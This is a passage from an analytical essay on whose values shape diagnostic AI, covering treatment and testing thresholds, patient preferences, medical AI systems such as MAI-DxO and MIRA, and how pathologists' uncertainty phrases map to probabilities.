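These figures probably overstate how badly doctors guess. *Decision Making About Breast Cancer Treatment* (Lee, Levin and Sepucha, 2008), an earlier report by some of the researchers who produced the figures, describes how survivors and professionals each rated facts and goals by their importance to patients' decisions. If the later survey worked the same way, 71% is the share of professionals who rated keeping the breast highly, not their estimate of how many patients would. The survivors were also looking back on decisions they had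 already made, and a woman who has had a mastectomy may have come to care less about keeping her breast. Still, these two problems are unlikely to explain all of the gap of 64 percentage points.

In the larynx study, 20% of patients would give up some life expectancy, but 46% of health professionals thought that their patients would. *A Review of Studies Examining Stated Preferences for Cancer Screening* describes the reviewers' own research on bowel cancer, in which doctors often predicted that patients would prefer no screening when the patients wanted it. In both studies doctors overestimated the wish for less aggressive care, but in the chemotherapy figures they overestimated the wish to live as long as possible, so no simple correction would fix their guesses.

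Doctors could ask patients what they prefer, but in *Measuring decision quality*, a study of a questionnaire on chemotherapy for early breast cancer, fewer than half of the patients said their doctor had done so.

Patients' first answers aren't always reliable either, because many don't know what a treatment will do. Mulley and his colleagues report that 40% fewer men prefer surgery for benign prostate disease once they know about the risk of sexual dysfunction. In a British trial, giving women information about abnormal menstrual bleeding and interviewing them about their preferences cut the rate of surgery from 48% to 38%. So without this help, about one woman in ten would have had an operation she didn't want once she understood the choice.

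### When nearly everyone would choose alike

Patients' preferences sometimes converge. According to *Risk acceptance and risk aversion* (2004), patients whose lung cancer is certain to progress and who have no other hope of cure will accept extremely high risks of complications and death from surgery, because they fear the cancer more than almost anything else. But uncertainty about the diagnosis, among other things, can restore their fear of surgery. Patients who would agree about surgery if they knew they had cancer may therefore disagree when the diagnosis is uncertain.

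In *The use of expert surrogates to evaluate clinical trials*, researchers asked doctors who treat lung cancer to imagine that they had a small, early lung tumour and no symptoms, and 81% chose surgery alone. This is close to agreement, but these doctors probably think more alike than their patients do.

The size of the benefit also affects how much patients disagree. A speaker quoted in CancerNetwork's *Operable lung cancer patients should have chemotherapy choice* said that more than half of patients would choose chemotherapy for a 1% improvement in the cure rate. The figure is rough, since it comes from a remark made in about 1998, but it suggests that patients disagree when the benefit is that small. The threshold model predicts more agreement as the benefit grows relative to the harm, because even people who feel quite differently about the harm then make the same choice.

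Suppose that immediate antibiotics add 0.5 to the utility of a patient who has bacterial meningitis and subtract 0.001 from the utility of one who doesn't. Treatment is then worthwhile if the probability of meningitis is above 0.001 / 0.501, or about 0.2%. For a patient who dislikes unnecessary antibiotics ten times as much, the threshold is about 2%. If the probability is 20%, both patients should have antibiotics immediately, and nobody needs to ask about their values first.

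Preferences therefore change the decision only when the probability falls between different patients' thresholds. For ovarian tumours, clinicians were prepared to defend thresholds from 5% to 40%. The choice of threshold within that range would not change the operation for a woman with a 2% or 70% risk, but it could for a woman with a 20% risk. Heckerman's rule also covered cases where all plausible patients would have wanted the same thing.

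### Whose values are in a threshold or a ranked list?

Many diagnostic programs calculate a probability and then recommend follow-up if it exceeds a fixed threshold. The threshold formula can be turned around to find out whose values would justify a given threshold:

| Fixed threshold | Correct for someone who thinks that... |
|---|---|
| 2% | missing a cancer is 49 times as bad as a needless follow-up |
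| 10% | missing a cancer is 9 times as bad |
| 50% | the two mistakes are equally bad |
| 80% | a needless follow-up is 4 times as bad as missing a cancer |

*Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, uses 80% as its example of a fixed threshold. Few patients would choose one that high, since the review of screening studies found that people tend to prefer false alarms to missed cancers. The 80% is only an illustration, but someone who sees the recommendation without the threshold can't tell whether a number like that was used.

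A ranked list of treatments can have the same problem. Watson for Oncology, an IBM system trained by specialists at a New York cancer centre, sorted treatments into recommended, worth considering and not recommended, and ranked them by disease-free survival. The ethicist Rosalind McDougall objected in 2019 that the system put length of life first for every patient and did not present this as a choice. For laryngeal cancer, such a list would rank removal of the larynx first whenever it gave better survival, even for the fifth of patients who would rather keep their voice.

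McDougall argued that the patient's values should determine the ranking from the start, even if doctors could still discuss the list with the patient and choose a treatment lower down. She proposed "value-flexible" systems, which would rank treatments by each patient's own goals.

*Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (Debrabander and Mertes, 2021) revisits the debate between Rosalind McDougall and the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, who thought McDougall had blurred the difference between giving evidence-based advice and making a decision. He is right that a ranked list doesn't force anyone to follow it. But when one treatment gives a longer life and another preserves speech, evidence alone can't rank them, because someone must first decide how much each outcome is worth.

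Hatherley (2023) argues in *Data over dialogue* that medical AI in general is more likely to damage trust, empathy and communication between clinicians and patients than to improve them. A value-flexible system could do some of that damage if it collects the patient's values and returns a tailored ranking, because the doctor and patient may then never have the conversation in which the patient works out what matters. But many doctors don't ask about preferences now, so often there would be no such conversation for the program to replace.

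The values in a language model are harder to find, because there may be no threshold or ranking rule to inspect. Researchers have to infer them from what the model recommends, which is what Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) set out to do in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* *Clinical AI needs visible value labels* describes a proposal to publish the results of such tests with each product. A hospital could then see, for example, that a model's recommendations match the preferences of most insurers but not those of most patients. The label would help the hospital choose a model, but it wouldn't make the model's values match those of any particular patient.

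### Rudner, Jeffrey and the neutral probability

Philosophers of science argued about this long before Pathfinder. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis. Anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We rightly demand more evidence that a drug is free of a deadly contaminant than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner concluded that scientists must make value judgements as part of doing science.

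Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let each user decide what to do. He argued that no single standard of evidence can suit everyone, because people will use the same hypothesis for different purposes and a mistake will harm some of them much more than others. If pathologists reported probabilities, as Heckerman hoped, they would be following Jeffrey's advice.

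Rudner had already argued that someone who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%. They have decided that the evidence for that number is good enough, so they haven't avoided the value judgement. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that being 90% confident of something isn't the same as accepting a further claim about one's confidence.

Rudner's original point applies more strongly to diagnosis than to most science. A physicist can accept a hypothesis provisionally and keep testing it, but a patient may start chemotherapy soon after the pathologist's report arrives.

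Jeffrey thought scientists should leave the choice to others because their users were many and had different stakes. This reasoning applies well to a developer who sells one program to hundreds of hospitals and can't know what any given patient wants, so it is a good reason not to build a single threshold into the software. It applies less well to a consultation, which concerns one patient who can usually answer questions, and it is no reason to stop a program from using a threshold that the patient has supplied.

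The rejoinder about accepting a probability is harder to dismiss for software than for people, because a program's probability is more than someone's state of mind. Its developers had to decide which patients' records it would learn from, what counted as cancer in those records, and when they had enough data to release it. Their view of which mistakes are worse may have influenced each decision.

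But these judgements differ greatly from the choice of a threshold. Anyone can check a program's calibration against what happens to patients, whatever their values, and developers can report a range when their data are thin. No amount of follow-up, however, could establish whether 10% or 40% is the right threshold for ovarian surgery. Reporting probabilities therefore doesn't remove every value judgement, but it removes the one that varies most from patient to patient and that evidence can't settle.

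### A threshold for each patient

Jonathan Birch, Kathleen Creel, Abhinav Jha and Anya Plutynski, a team from philosophy and biomedical engineering, applied this reasoning to breast screening in a 2022 commentary in *Nature Medicine*. They compared three ways of turning an AI system's probability of cancer into a decision about whether to call a woman back for a biopsy:

- The software applies a fixed threshold and shows only the recommendation.
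- The software shows the probability, and the clinician and patient decide what to do about it.
- The software combines the probability with the patient's own values and makes a recommendation for that patient.

They reject the fixed threshold and think either of the other two designs could work if a clinician is involved. According to Washington University in St. Louis, where two of them work, the patient fills in a questionnaire about risk in both designs. In one, the doctor receives the answers along with the AI's probability and makes the decision. In the other, the AI uses the answers to make a recommendation, which the doctor can reject.

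The team also surveyed patient advocacy groups affiliated with Washington University, Stanford and Johns Hopkins (Birch, Creel and colleagues, 2021, *Survey of patient advocacy groups regarding the use of AI*). The Stanford article mentions focus groups, but the published data come from this survey. Most respondents were comfortable with AI only if a human also read the scan. Most also worried that a person or a program might hide uncertainty from them or deal with it without considering their values. The survey was small and its respondents had chosen to join an advocacy group, so we can't generalize from it to all patients. But a larger and more diverse survey supports the first finding. RSNA, the North American radiology society, reported in 2025 that fewer than 5% of women were comfortable with AI alone reading their mammogram.

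The questionnaire would resemble those that financial advisers use to measure an investor's risk tolerance. A patient might rate how strongly she agrees with the statement "I would rather risk complications from surgery on a benign tumour than miss a cancer." Patients do seem to have such general attitudes. *Discussing the potential consequences of a diagnostic label before routine non-cancer screening* mentions research that distinguishes "maximisers", who want optional tests and treatments, from "minimisers", who want them only when necessary.

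It isn't obvious how to convert such answers into a threshold. A woman who strongly agrees with the statement might think a missed cancer is 5 times as bad as needless surgery, which would put her threshold at 17%, or 100 times as bad, which would put it at 1%. The Stanford article suggests that a patient who is averse to treatment might have a threshold of 90%. The formula gives that threshold only if the patient thinks a needless follow-up is nine times as bad as a missed cancer, and very few people who dislike hospitals can believe that.

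Birch and his co-authors acknowledge several other difficulties. The wording of a question can change the answer, many patients have never heard of overdiagnosis, and some have no settled preference. Patients who can't or don't want to answer would need a default threshold, so their cases would still depend on someone else's values.

### Should the program personalise the decision instead?

A critic of Heckerman's policy can use all this evidence to argue that if patients' preferences differ and we can find out what they are, we should tailor the decision to each patient instead of forbidding the program to make it. The ban leaves the choice with clinicians, who often misjudge what their patients want and often don't ask.

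Heckerman said in 1991 that measuring every patient's utilities would take far too long. But Nathwani's 60 hours of answers covered every pairing of more than 60 diseases, and a patient with two possible diseases and one possible treatment would have far fewer questions to answer. The treatment threshold depends only on the ratio of *B* to *H*, so one question is enough in principle: how many times worse would it be to leave the disease untreated than to have the treatment needlessly? Patient A would answer 14 and patient B about 2.3, which give thresholds of 6.7% and 30%. More diseases and treatments would require more questions, but answering them would take far less than 60 hours.

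The answers don't have to be very accurate, either. Imagine a clinic where 80% of patients are like A, 20% are like B, and all of them have a 15% probability of Hodgkin's disease. Treatment is worth +0.0625 to each patient like A and −0.15 to each patient like B. The average gain per patient over treating nobody is:

Treat everyone: 0.8 × 0.0625 − 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.02

Ask, then treat only those like A: 0.8 × 0.0625 = 0.05

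If the questionnaire puts a fraction *e* of each group in the wrong category, the gain from asking falls to 0.05 − 0.08*e*. This is still more than the 0.02 gained from the best single rule as long as *e* is below 37.5%. A questionnaire that misclassified a third of patients would therefore still do slightly better than that rule, if asking had no downsides.

A questionnaire may measure preferences imperfectly, because people's answers can shift with the wording. McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) found that surgery became much more attractive relative to radiotherapy when they described the results as chances of living instead of chances of dying. But preferences aren't just noise. In a companion study on breast-cancer surgery, also called *Measuring decision quality*, patients rated their goals twice. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the match between the two ratings was 0.87 for keeping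 the breast and 0.61 for avoiding the hassle of radiotherapy. Patients seem to be most consistent about the goals they are most likely to have thought about.

Language models might also use an ordinary written statement to take a patient's values into account. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) describes several methods. One adds examples to the model's instructions, such as recommending less aggressive care for patients who put quality of life first. Another has a second model check the recommendation against what the patient said. The examples show the model which way to adjust its advice but not how far. Patients A and B differ mostly in degree, and both might say that they fear chemotherapy but fear cancer more.

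The critic is right about the choice of treatment. Heckerman's argument was against using another person's utilities, so it doesn't apply to a program that uses the patient's own. If most patients would choose the same treatment, the program may not need to ask about their preferences.

A program that knows patient A's values can report a 15% probability of Hodgkin's disease and recommend treatment, and it would gain nothing by adding that A has the disease. If it tailored the diagnosis itself to each patient's preferences, it would report Hodgkin's disease for patient A and mononucleosis for patient B on identical evidence. The next doctor to open A's file would read "Hodgkin's disease" as a finding about A's lymph node, when there is an 85% chance that it is false. The Stanford article comes close to this mistake when it asks whether a doctor should tell a patient who hates unnecessary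 procedures that there is nothing to worry about. That patient may well be right to decline a biopsy, but her preferences don't affect whether she has cancer.

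## Does recommending the next test avoid the need for value judgments?

Heckerman let Pathfinder recommend the next feature to examine because those recommendations, unlike its diagnoses, did not depend much on its utilities. If the same is true of medical tests in general, a system that only recommends tests could leave patients' values aside until someone has to choose a treatment.

But many tests, unlike another look at a slide, can hurt the patient, delay treatment or find a disease that would never have caused trouble. It matters more whose utilities the system uses when it recommends these tests.

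### One test for two patients

At a 15% probability of Hodgkin's disease and with no further evidence, patient A should have treatment and patient B should not. The benefit of treatment is 0.70 for both, but the harm from needless treatment is 0.05 for A and 0.30 for B.

Now suppose A and B can have a test with 90% sensitivity (90% of people with the disease test positive) and 90% specificity (90% of people without it test negative). Of 1,000 patients like A and B, 150 have Hodgkin's disease, and 135 of those test positive. 85 of the 850 without it also test positive.

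Probability after a positive result = 135 / (135 + 85) = 0.61

Probability after a negative result = 15 / (15 + 765) = 0.02

A positive result puts both patients above their treatment thresholds (0.067 for A and 0.30 for B), and a negative result puts both below, so after the test they should make the same choice. This is a good reason to seek more evidence before asking about values, because the evidence may make the difference in values irrelevant.

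The test is still worth more to B than to A. It changes A's treatment only if it is negative, which gives a 0.765 chance of sparing A needless treatment and a 0.015 chance of leaving a real cancer untreated. It changes B's treatment only if it is positive:

Value for A = 0.765 × 0.05 − 0.015 × 0.70 = 0.028

Value for B = 0.135 × 0.70 − 0.085 × 0.30 = 0.069

If the test is free and harmless, both A and B should have it. If the test itself does harm equal to 0.04, it leaves A worse off by 0.012 and B better off by 0.029, so A should go straight to treatment and only B should have the test.

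A harm of 0.04 is very large. If the worst outcome on the scale is death, it equals 40,000 micromorts, whereas Nathwani put two weeks of needless antibiotics at 5 micromorts. At a 15% probability, A and B would therefore agree about almost every test short of major surgery. But only the proportions matter, so if the disease were a hundredth as serious, and the benefit and harms of treatment were also a hundredth as large, A and B would disagree in the same way about a test with a harm of 0.0004. The example also ignores that A and B might disagree about how bad the test itself is.

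### Testing thresholds

Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds show at which probabilities a test is worth having. Let *T* be the harm of the test, on the same scale as *B* and *H*, and let *Se* and *Sp* be its sensitivity and specificity. Testing is better than doing nothing when

*p* × *Se* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*) × *H* − *T* > 0

It is better than treating immediately when the needless treatment it prevents outweighs the cancers it misses and its own harm:

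(1 − *p*) × *Sp* × *H* − *p* × (1 − *Se*) × *B* − *T* > 0

Solving each for *p* gives the lower threshold, called the testing threshold, and the upper one, called the test-treatment threshold:

Testing threshold = [(1 − *Sp*) × *H* + *T*] / [(1 − *Sp*) × *H* + *Se* × *B*]

Test-treatment threshold = [*Sp* × *H* − *T*] / [*Sp* × *H* + (1 − *Se*) × *B*]

For the same 90% test, A and B get these ranges:

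| Harm of the test (*T*) | A should have the test between | B should have the test between |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% and 39% | 4.5% and 79% |
| 0.02 | 3.9% and 22% | 7.6% and 74% |
| 0.04 | never | 10.6% and 68% |

If the test is harmless, both patients should have it at any probability from 4.5% to 39%. Within that range, a program could use either patient's utilities and give the right advice to both, much as Heckerman observed. The range shrinks as the test becomes more harmful, and disappears by the time the harm reaches 0.04.

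Outside the shared range, even a free test has a different value for A and B. If the probability of Hodgkin's is 50%, a negative result would lower it to 10%, which is still above A's treatment threshold. A should have treatment whatever the result, so the test has no decision value for A, but it has a value of 0.10 for B.

A program could avoid utilities by recommending whichever test most reduces uncertainty about the diagnosis, but it would still be making a value judgement. It would treat every distinction between diseases as equally worth making, even when the diseases have the same treatment, and few patients would agree with that. It could also recommend tests that don't help the patient, since this test reduces uncertainty most at exactly 50%, where it is worthless to A.

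Delay can be the main harm of a test. In the earlier meningitis example, the probability of disease was 20%, and antibiotics had a benefit of 0.5 for a patient with meningitis and a harm of 0.001 for a patient without it. If waiting for a result would lose a tenth of the benefit, the expected loss is 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01. Even a perfect test would prevent only 0.80 × 0.001 = 0.0008 of expected harm from needless antibiotics, or 0.008 for a patient who dislikes them ten times as much. Both patients should have antibiotics before the result comes back. A system that can recommend tests but not treatment can't give that advice, and a doctor who waits for its next recommendation could do serious harm.

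### When to stop

A and B agree after one test but may disagree about having another. Suppose a second free test is just as accurate and its errors are independent of the first test's. Two conflicting results would cancel out and return the probability to 15%, where A should have treatment and B should not.

After a positive first result, A should therefore stop testing, because a negative second result would leave A at 15%, still wanting treatment. A negative second result would change B's decision, so the second test is worth 0.061 to B. After a negative first result, B should stop, because even a positive second result would not make treatment worthwhile. A positive second result would make it worthwhile for A, so the second test is worth 0.007 to A.

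A program might keep testing until one disease is at least 80% probable. After a positive result, Hodgkin's disease is at 61%, so the program orders the second test. After a negative result, mononucleosis is at 98%, so it stops. Both decisions are right for B and wrong for A, even though the rule includes no utilities and looks purely technical.

MAI-DxO, the Microsoft system with a simulated panel of doctors, has a rule for deciding when to name a disease. Forbidding it to name one wouldn't remove the need for value judgments, because it would still have to stop recommending tests at some point, and users could reasonably take stopping to mean that they know enough to act.

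### When a free result does harm

In decision theory, a free and harmless test can't make a patient worse off on average, because anyone who doesn't want to act on the result can ignore it. But this assumes that the patient's own values determine what happens next.

Suppose A and B each have only a 2% probability of Hodgkin's disease. A positive result from the 90% test would raise it to about 16%. A should then have treatment, but B should still decline it, so the test has no decision value for B. If the hospital nevertheless treats everyone who tests positive, the effect of the test on each patient is:

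A: 0.018 × 0.70 − 0.098 × 0.05 = +0.008

B: 0.018 × 0.70 − 0.098 × 0.30 = −0.017

A free, painless test has made B worse off. The program that recommended it might never have mentioned treatment.

A correct result can also do harm through overdiagnosis, which means finding a disease that would never have troubled the patient. Suppose the disease that A and B may have is a slow-growing cancer instead of Hodgkin's disease, again with a probability of 15%. Suppose also that half of such cancers would never cause harm, and that treating those is as bad as treating a healthy person. The test is now worth 0.033 to A, slightly more than before, because A has less reason to accept treatment without it. Its value to B falls from 0.069 to 0.0015, because even a positive result barely justifies treatment for B. A program built on the assumption that every cancer is worth finding would recommend the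 test much too strongly to B.

AI could make this problem more common. In Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, the physician Rajiva Gupta points out that AI may detect more abnormalities and so prompt more follow-up, even as it shortens individual tasks. Gupta also argues that automating diagnosis can't determine whether a patient wants the treatment.

### How MAI-DxO chooses tests

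MAI-DxO's panel has five doctors. One ranks the three most likely diseases, and another chooses tests. A third, the challenger, looks for contradictory evidence and proposes tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis. The fourth argues for cheaper tests that would give the same information and vetoes expensive ones that are unlikely to reveal much. The fifth checks that the panel is consistent and has given valid test names. In some configurations, the panel also sees the estimated price of its tests and can cancel them.

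Nori and colleagues give an example where this worked well. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model suspected a reaction to antibiotics and ordered a brain scan and a recording of brain activity. It reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel used the same model but from the start considered poisons available in the hospital. It asked the patient about hand sanitiser, confirmed the answer with a targeted blood test, and made the right diagnosis for $795.

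Nori and colleagues charged $300 for a visit, which covered questions and physical examination. To price a test, a language model matched it to a US billing code and looked up the code in a 2023 price list from one large health system. The researchers used price to represent invasiveness and delay as well as expense, but price is a poor guide to what patients mind. A brain scan can cost more than a needle in the spine, but many patients would much rather have the scan. The researchers acknowledge that a practical system would also need to account for risk, discomfort and waiting times.

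The patient's preferences played no part, and none of the five doctors has the job of asking about them. Choosing a configuration still requires deciding how much a correct diagnosis is worth. Pooling the work of several panels raised accuracy from 79.9% to 85.5% but also raised the cost per case from $2,397 to $7,184, or about $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. That could be worth paying if the diagnosis leads to a cure but not if it changes nothing, and a patient paying the bill may see it differently from an insurer.

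The short list of diseases also affects which tests are recommended. For the chest-pain patient in the opening example, the three most likely causes are reflux, muscle or joint pain, and acute coronary syndrome. A list of three would leave out the clot in the lung and the tear in the aorta, which together account for half of that patient's risk of death or cardiac arrest. The tests that best distinguish the three listed causes might therefore miss the other two, unless the challenger raised them.

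The comparison put the physicians at a disadvantage. Nori and colleagues recruited 21 of them, 17 from primary care and four hospital generalists, and told them not to use search engines, language models or any other outside source. In practice, a generalist with a case this difficult would look things up or refer the patient to a specialist. The best physician scored 41%, about twice the average.

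Microsoft published a peer-reviewed version in *Science* on 22 October 2026, with newer models and fairer conditions for the physicians. On the same 304 journal cases, the system scored 83%. According to Mediafax's *Microsoft a dezvoltat un AI care pune diagnostice pas cu pas*, generalists scored 36% with textbooks and online resources and about 22% without them. The study still didn't compare the system with specialists or medical teams.

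The new version also includes 325 emergency cases, on which the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports that the system's estimated testing costs were lower than the physicians' on both sets of cases. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that the emergency set includes only patients admitted to the hospital with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the records and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13. If the other records have a similar error rate, the scores on this set are only approximate.

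The language model accounts for most of the accuracy, and the panel mainly saves money on unusually difficult cases. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that GPT-5 with only a short prompt scored 78.9% on the journal cases at about $8,400 each. Adding the panel cut the cost by about $3,000 per case and raised accuracy by about four percentage points. On the emergency cases, the panel made no significant difference to cost or accuracy.

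### How MIRA chooses tests

In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) tested MIRA on more ordinary emergencies, such as appendicitis, pneumonia and urinary infections. MIRA is an AI agent, a language model that works through a task in steps and can use other software. In a simulated hospital record system, it can question a patient, order tests, prescribe drugs, schedule operations and admit the patient. A second language model plays the patient, using notes from real cases at a Boston hospital.

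In 311 of these cases, MIRA made the right diagnosis 87.8% of the time. Four board-certified physicians from a German university hospital, who split the same cases among themselves, scored 78.1%. A second group, mostly doctors still in training, scored 71.1%. The physicians questioned the same simulated patient and could order the same tests, through an interface designed to resemble hospital software.

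MIRA doesn't calculate the value of a test. A planning tool, another language model, reads the conversation and the results so far and writes out the next steps. MIRA then orders tests and revises the plan until it admits the patient with a working diagnosis or the conversation reaches 20 turns. MIRA has no estimate of what tests cost. Ferber and colleagues suggest that future versions could include a "steward" like the cost-conscious doctor in MAI-DxO.

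MIRA ordered 51.1% of the blood measurements that the Boston hospital had recorded, compared with 28.3% for the board-certified physicians. It ordered slightly less imaging than they did. Some of the difference in blood tests may come from the interface. Hospitals usually offer blood tests in panels, so one order returns many measurements, but here doctors had to tick each measurement separately. A typical patient had about 36 measurements on record, so a busy doctor might well tick fewer boxes than a program would.

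The study scored test choices mainly by comparing them with what the hospital had done. On a combined measure that penalised extra tests twice as heavily as missing ones, MIRA was closer to the hospital's choices than the physicians were. But hospitals order some tests out of habit, and matching the hospital on a blood test that couldn't have changed the treatment still improved MIRA's score.

A referee quoted in the journal's *Peer Review File* worried that so much testing would raise costs, produce incidental findings and lead to harmful investigations. The referee wrote that an agent that becomes more accurate just by ordering more tests "is not necessarily intelligent — it is just expensive". The researchers replied that the excess was limited to blood tests, which do little harm, and the referee accepted this.

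That reply is right about the blood sample but may underestimate the consequences of the results. Laboratories usually set the normal range of a measurement so that about 5% of healthy people fall outside it. MIRA typically ordered seven more of the recorded measurements per patient than the board-certified physicians. If seven measurements were independent, a healthy person would have a 30% chance of at least one abnormal result (1 − 0.95⁷ = 0.30). The true chance is lower because many blood measurements are correlated, but some abnormal results would still lead to scans or biopsies that nobody would otherwise have ordered.

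Patient preferences played no part here either. The simulated patient could answer only from the recorded history of the illness and had instructions to reply "I don't know" to anything else. If MIRA had asked how a patient felt about surgery or a night in hospital, it would usually have received that reply.

### Stopping too early and ordering too much

Doctors call it premature closure when someone settles on a diagnosis before considering enough alternatives. In the 2025 tests, Nori and colleagues found that weaker language models did this, and that their testing costs looked low because they never ordered tests to confirm or rule out the diseases they hadn't considered. The value-of-information calculation has the same weakness, because a test for a disease that isn't on the list appears to have no value.

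Stronger models tended to order too much instead. Among the models without a panel, o3 was the most accurate but also the most expensive, at $7,850 per case. It could still settle on an early idea, as with the hand sanitiser, while ordering expensive tests that didn't help. So a long list of tests doesn't show that a system has considered many diseases. Explicit roles seem to help most when the model is weak. According to UA.News, the panel raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, from 46.4% to nearly 69%.

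MIRA was also biased towards caution when deciding whom to admit to hospital. Ferber and colleagues tested a modified version on 80 constructed cases of pneumonia or pulmonary embolism. It admitted every patient who needed admission, but also 6 of the 20 patients with pulmonary embolism who could have gone home. Many patients would accept an unnecessary night in hospital to avoid a small risk of dying at home, but others would not, and the system had no way to determine which a given patient would prefer.

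These models are now some way behind the best ones. MIRA runs on GPT-4o, from 2024, so current systems may well behave differently. But the simulations leave out most of the harm of overtesting, and better models won't solve that measurement problem. The journal cases include no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often MAI-DxO finds a disease that isn't there. When a panel asks for a test that the original doctors never ordered, the simulation invents a result consistent with the rest of the case. An unnecessary test therefore adds to the bill but is unlikely to produce a misleading finding. In MIRA's simulation, tests the original doctors hadn't ordered came back as "N/A", according to the referee. Nori and colleagues had abandoned a similar response because it hinted that the request was off track.

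### How neutral is a rule that allows only test recommendations?

The rule was close to neutral for Pathfinder, and would be for many blood tests and questions about symptoms. It becomes less neutral as the test becomes more burdensome, as the probability moves towards either end of the testing range, and when doctors tend to treat whatever a test finds.

A system could check for this by repeating its calculation with a range of plausible utilities. If A and B represent the extremes, it could recommend the harmless 90% test at any probability from 4.5% to 39% without asking about values, because A, B and every patient between them would want it. Outside that range, or if the test carries a real risk, the system would need to ask how bad the patient would find the test, and how much worse it would be to leave the disease untreated than to treat it needlessly. It could also state in advance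 what each result would change. B could then see that, at a 2% probability, a positive result should not lead to treatment, and decline the test.

This check would also work for deciding when to stop testing. If another test would be worth having for some patients but not others, the program could report that instead of ending its recommendations once it reaches a fixed level of certainty.

Microsoft plans to try MAI-DxO on consenting patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, alongside their usual care, and compare its recommendations with doctors' decisions. Unlike the simulated patients, these patients could tell the system how they feel about a test before anyone orders it.

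## Can clinicians and AI systems state uncertainty as usable probabilities?

Heckerman hoped that his ban would lead pathologists to put probabilities in their reports. Pathologists already express uncertainty often, but in words. According to *What factors influence cellular pathologists' confidence in case reporting?*, 35% of surgical pathology reports contain some expression of uncertainty, such as "suspicious for" or "consistent with". Numbers would help if doctors disagree about what these phrases mean and whoever supplies the numbers can get them roughly right.

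### What do the phrases mean?

Jaber, Ammar and Sughayer (2024), in *Communicating uncertainty in pathology reports*, surveyed 7 pathologists and 29 other doctors, mostly surgeons and oncologists, at a cancer centre in Jordan. Each doctor read nine short diagnoses, rated how certain each one sounded from 1 to 10, and said whether they would start treatment. These are the average ratings for six of the phrases:

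| Phrase | Pathologists | Other doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinite for | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Cannot rule out | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| Cannot exclude | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| Suspicious for | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Compatible with | 7.8 | 9.1 |
| Consistent with | 8.8 | 9.4 |

The averages were close, but individual doctors disagreed widely. Pathologists all rated "indefinite for" at 4 or 5, while the other doctors' ratings ran from 1 to 8. Some of the other doctors rated "favor" at 10 and others at 1. None of the pathologists would start treatment for a bone tumour described as "suspicious for osteosarcoma", but almost half of the other doctors would. A pathologist who uses that phrase to suggest another biopsy could therefore find that the patient has started chemotherapy.

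The survey doesn't show that pathologists are more consistent, because it was small and 29 people will usually give a wider range of answers than 7. The difference over treatment could also be due to chance. *Use of modifying phrases in surgical pathology reports* (2022), a survey of 160 physicians at one institution, found no significant difference between pathologists and the doctors who read their reports. The physicians also ranked the phrases in a consistent order on average. In *Communication in radiology*, radiologists at a cancer centre rated "suggestive of" 7.8 out of 10 on average, and referring doctors rated it 7.6.

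But agreement between averages does little to protect a patient, because one pathologist writes the report and usually one clinician acts on it. Both surveys found wide variation between individuals, as did Bracamonte, Gibson and colleagues in each of four groups of doctors at a teaching hospital. *Communicating certainty in pathology reports* (Gibson, McKinnon and Bentley, 2022) found the strongest agreement on "diagnostic of" and "consistent with", and the weakest on "suspicious for" and "compatible with".

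How doctors act on a phrase also depends on the rest of the sentence. "Cannot exclude" and "cannot rule out" ought to mean the same thing, but in the Jordanian survey most doctors would treat a fungal lung infection described with the first phrase and would not treat pancreatic cancer described with the second. They may have given the two diseases similar probabilities and applied a higher treatment threshold to the cancer, which would be reasonable. Readers can't tell from the phrase alone whether two doctors disagree about the probability or the threshold.

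*Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) points out that "probably pneumonia" and "probably pneumonia given patient history" convey different degrees of certainty. The researchers therefore had language models compare whole sentences in pairs and decide which expressed more certainty, rather than giving each hedging phrase a fixed probability.

### Do the phrases match what doctors find later?

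A phrase that everyone understands in the same way could still match the final diagnosis poorly. *Likelihood of Neoplasia for Diagnoses Modified by Probability Terms* compared phrases in lymph-node reports for dogs and cats with the final diagnoses. "Probable" diagnoses were right in 77% of 43 cases, and "possible" ones in 87% of 15. The samples are too small to show that "possible" diagnoses are more reliable, but readers could clearly learn very little from which of the two words a report used. Only "cannot rule out", which was right in 2 of 7 cases, differed significantly from the rest.

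In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) developed a way to measure how well radiologists' expressions of certainty match how often findings are present. They represent each phrase as a spread of probabilities, because a doctor who writes "likely" rarely has an exact number in mind and readers interpret the word differently. They found that radiologists were underconfident when writing "possibly", meaning that the finding was present more often than the word suggests, and overconfident when writing "likely". The method also calculates a correction, which might be to change 30% of a radiologist's uses of "likely" to "maybe".

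Confidence was also a poor guide to agreement in *CheXthought* (2026), a collection of doctors' written reasoning about chest X-rays. In 23.0% of cases the reader sounded confident while disagreeing with the original report, and in 22.7% the reader sounded uncertain while agreeing with it. The original report may have been wrong in some of these cases, so the 23.0% isn't an error rate. But a clinician with two reports on the same X-ray couldn't safely trust the more confidently worded one.

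### Standard scales help, but they are coarse

One solution is to keep the words and fix their meanings. *The LELEX initiative to enhance cancer imaging communication* describes a scale that a panel of specialists agreed on for cancer scans:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Consistent with | Above 90% |
| Suggestive of | About 75% |
| Possible | About 50% |
| Less likely | Below 25% |

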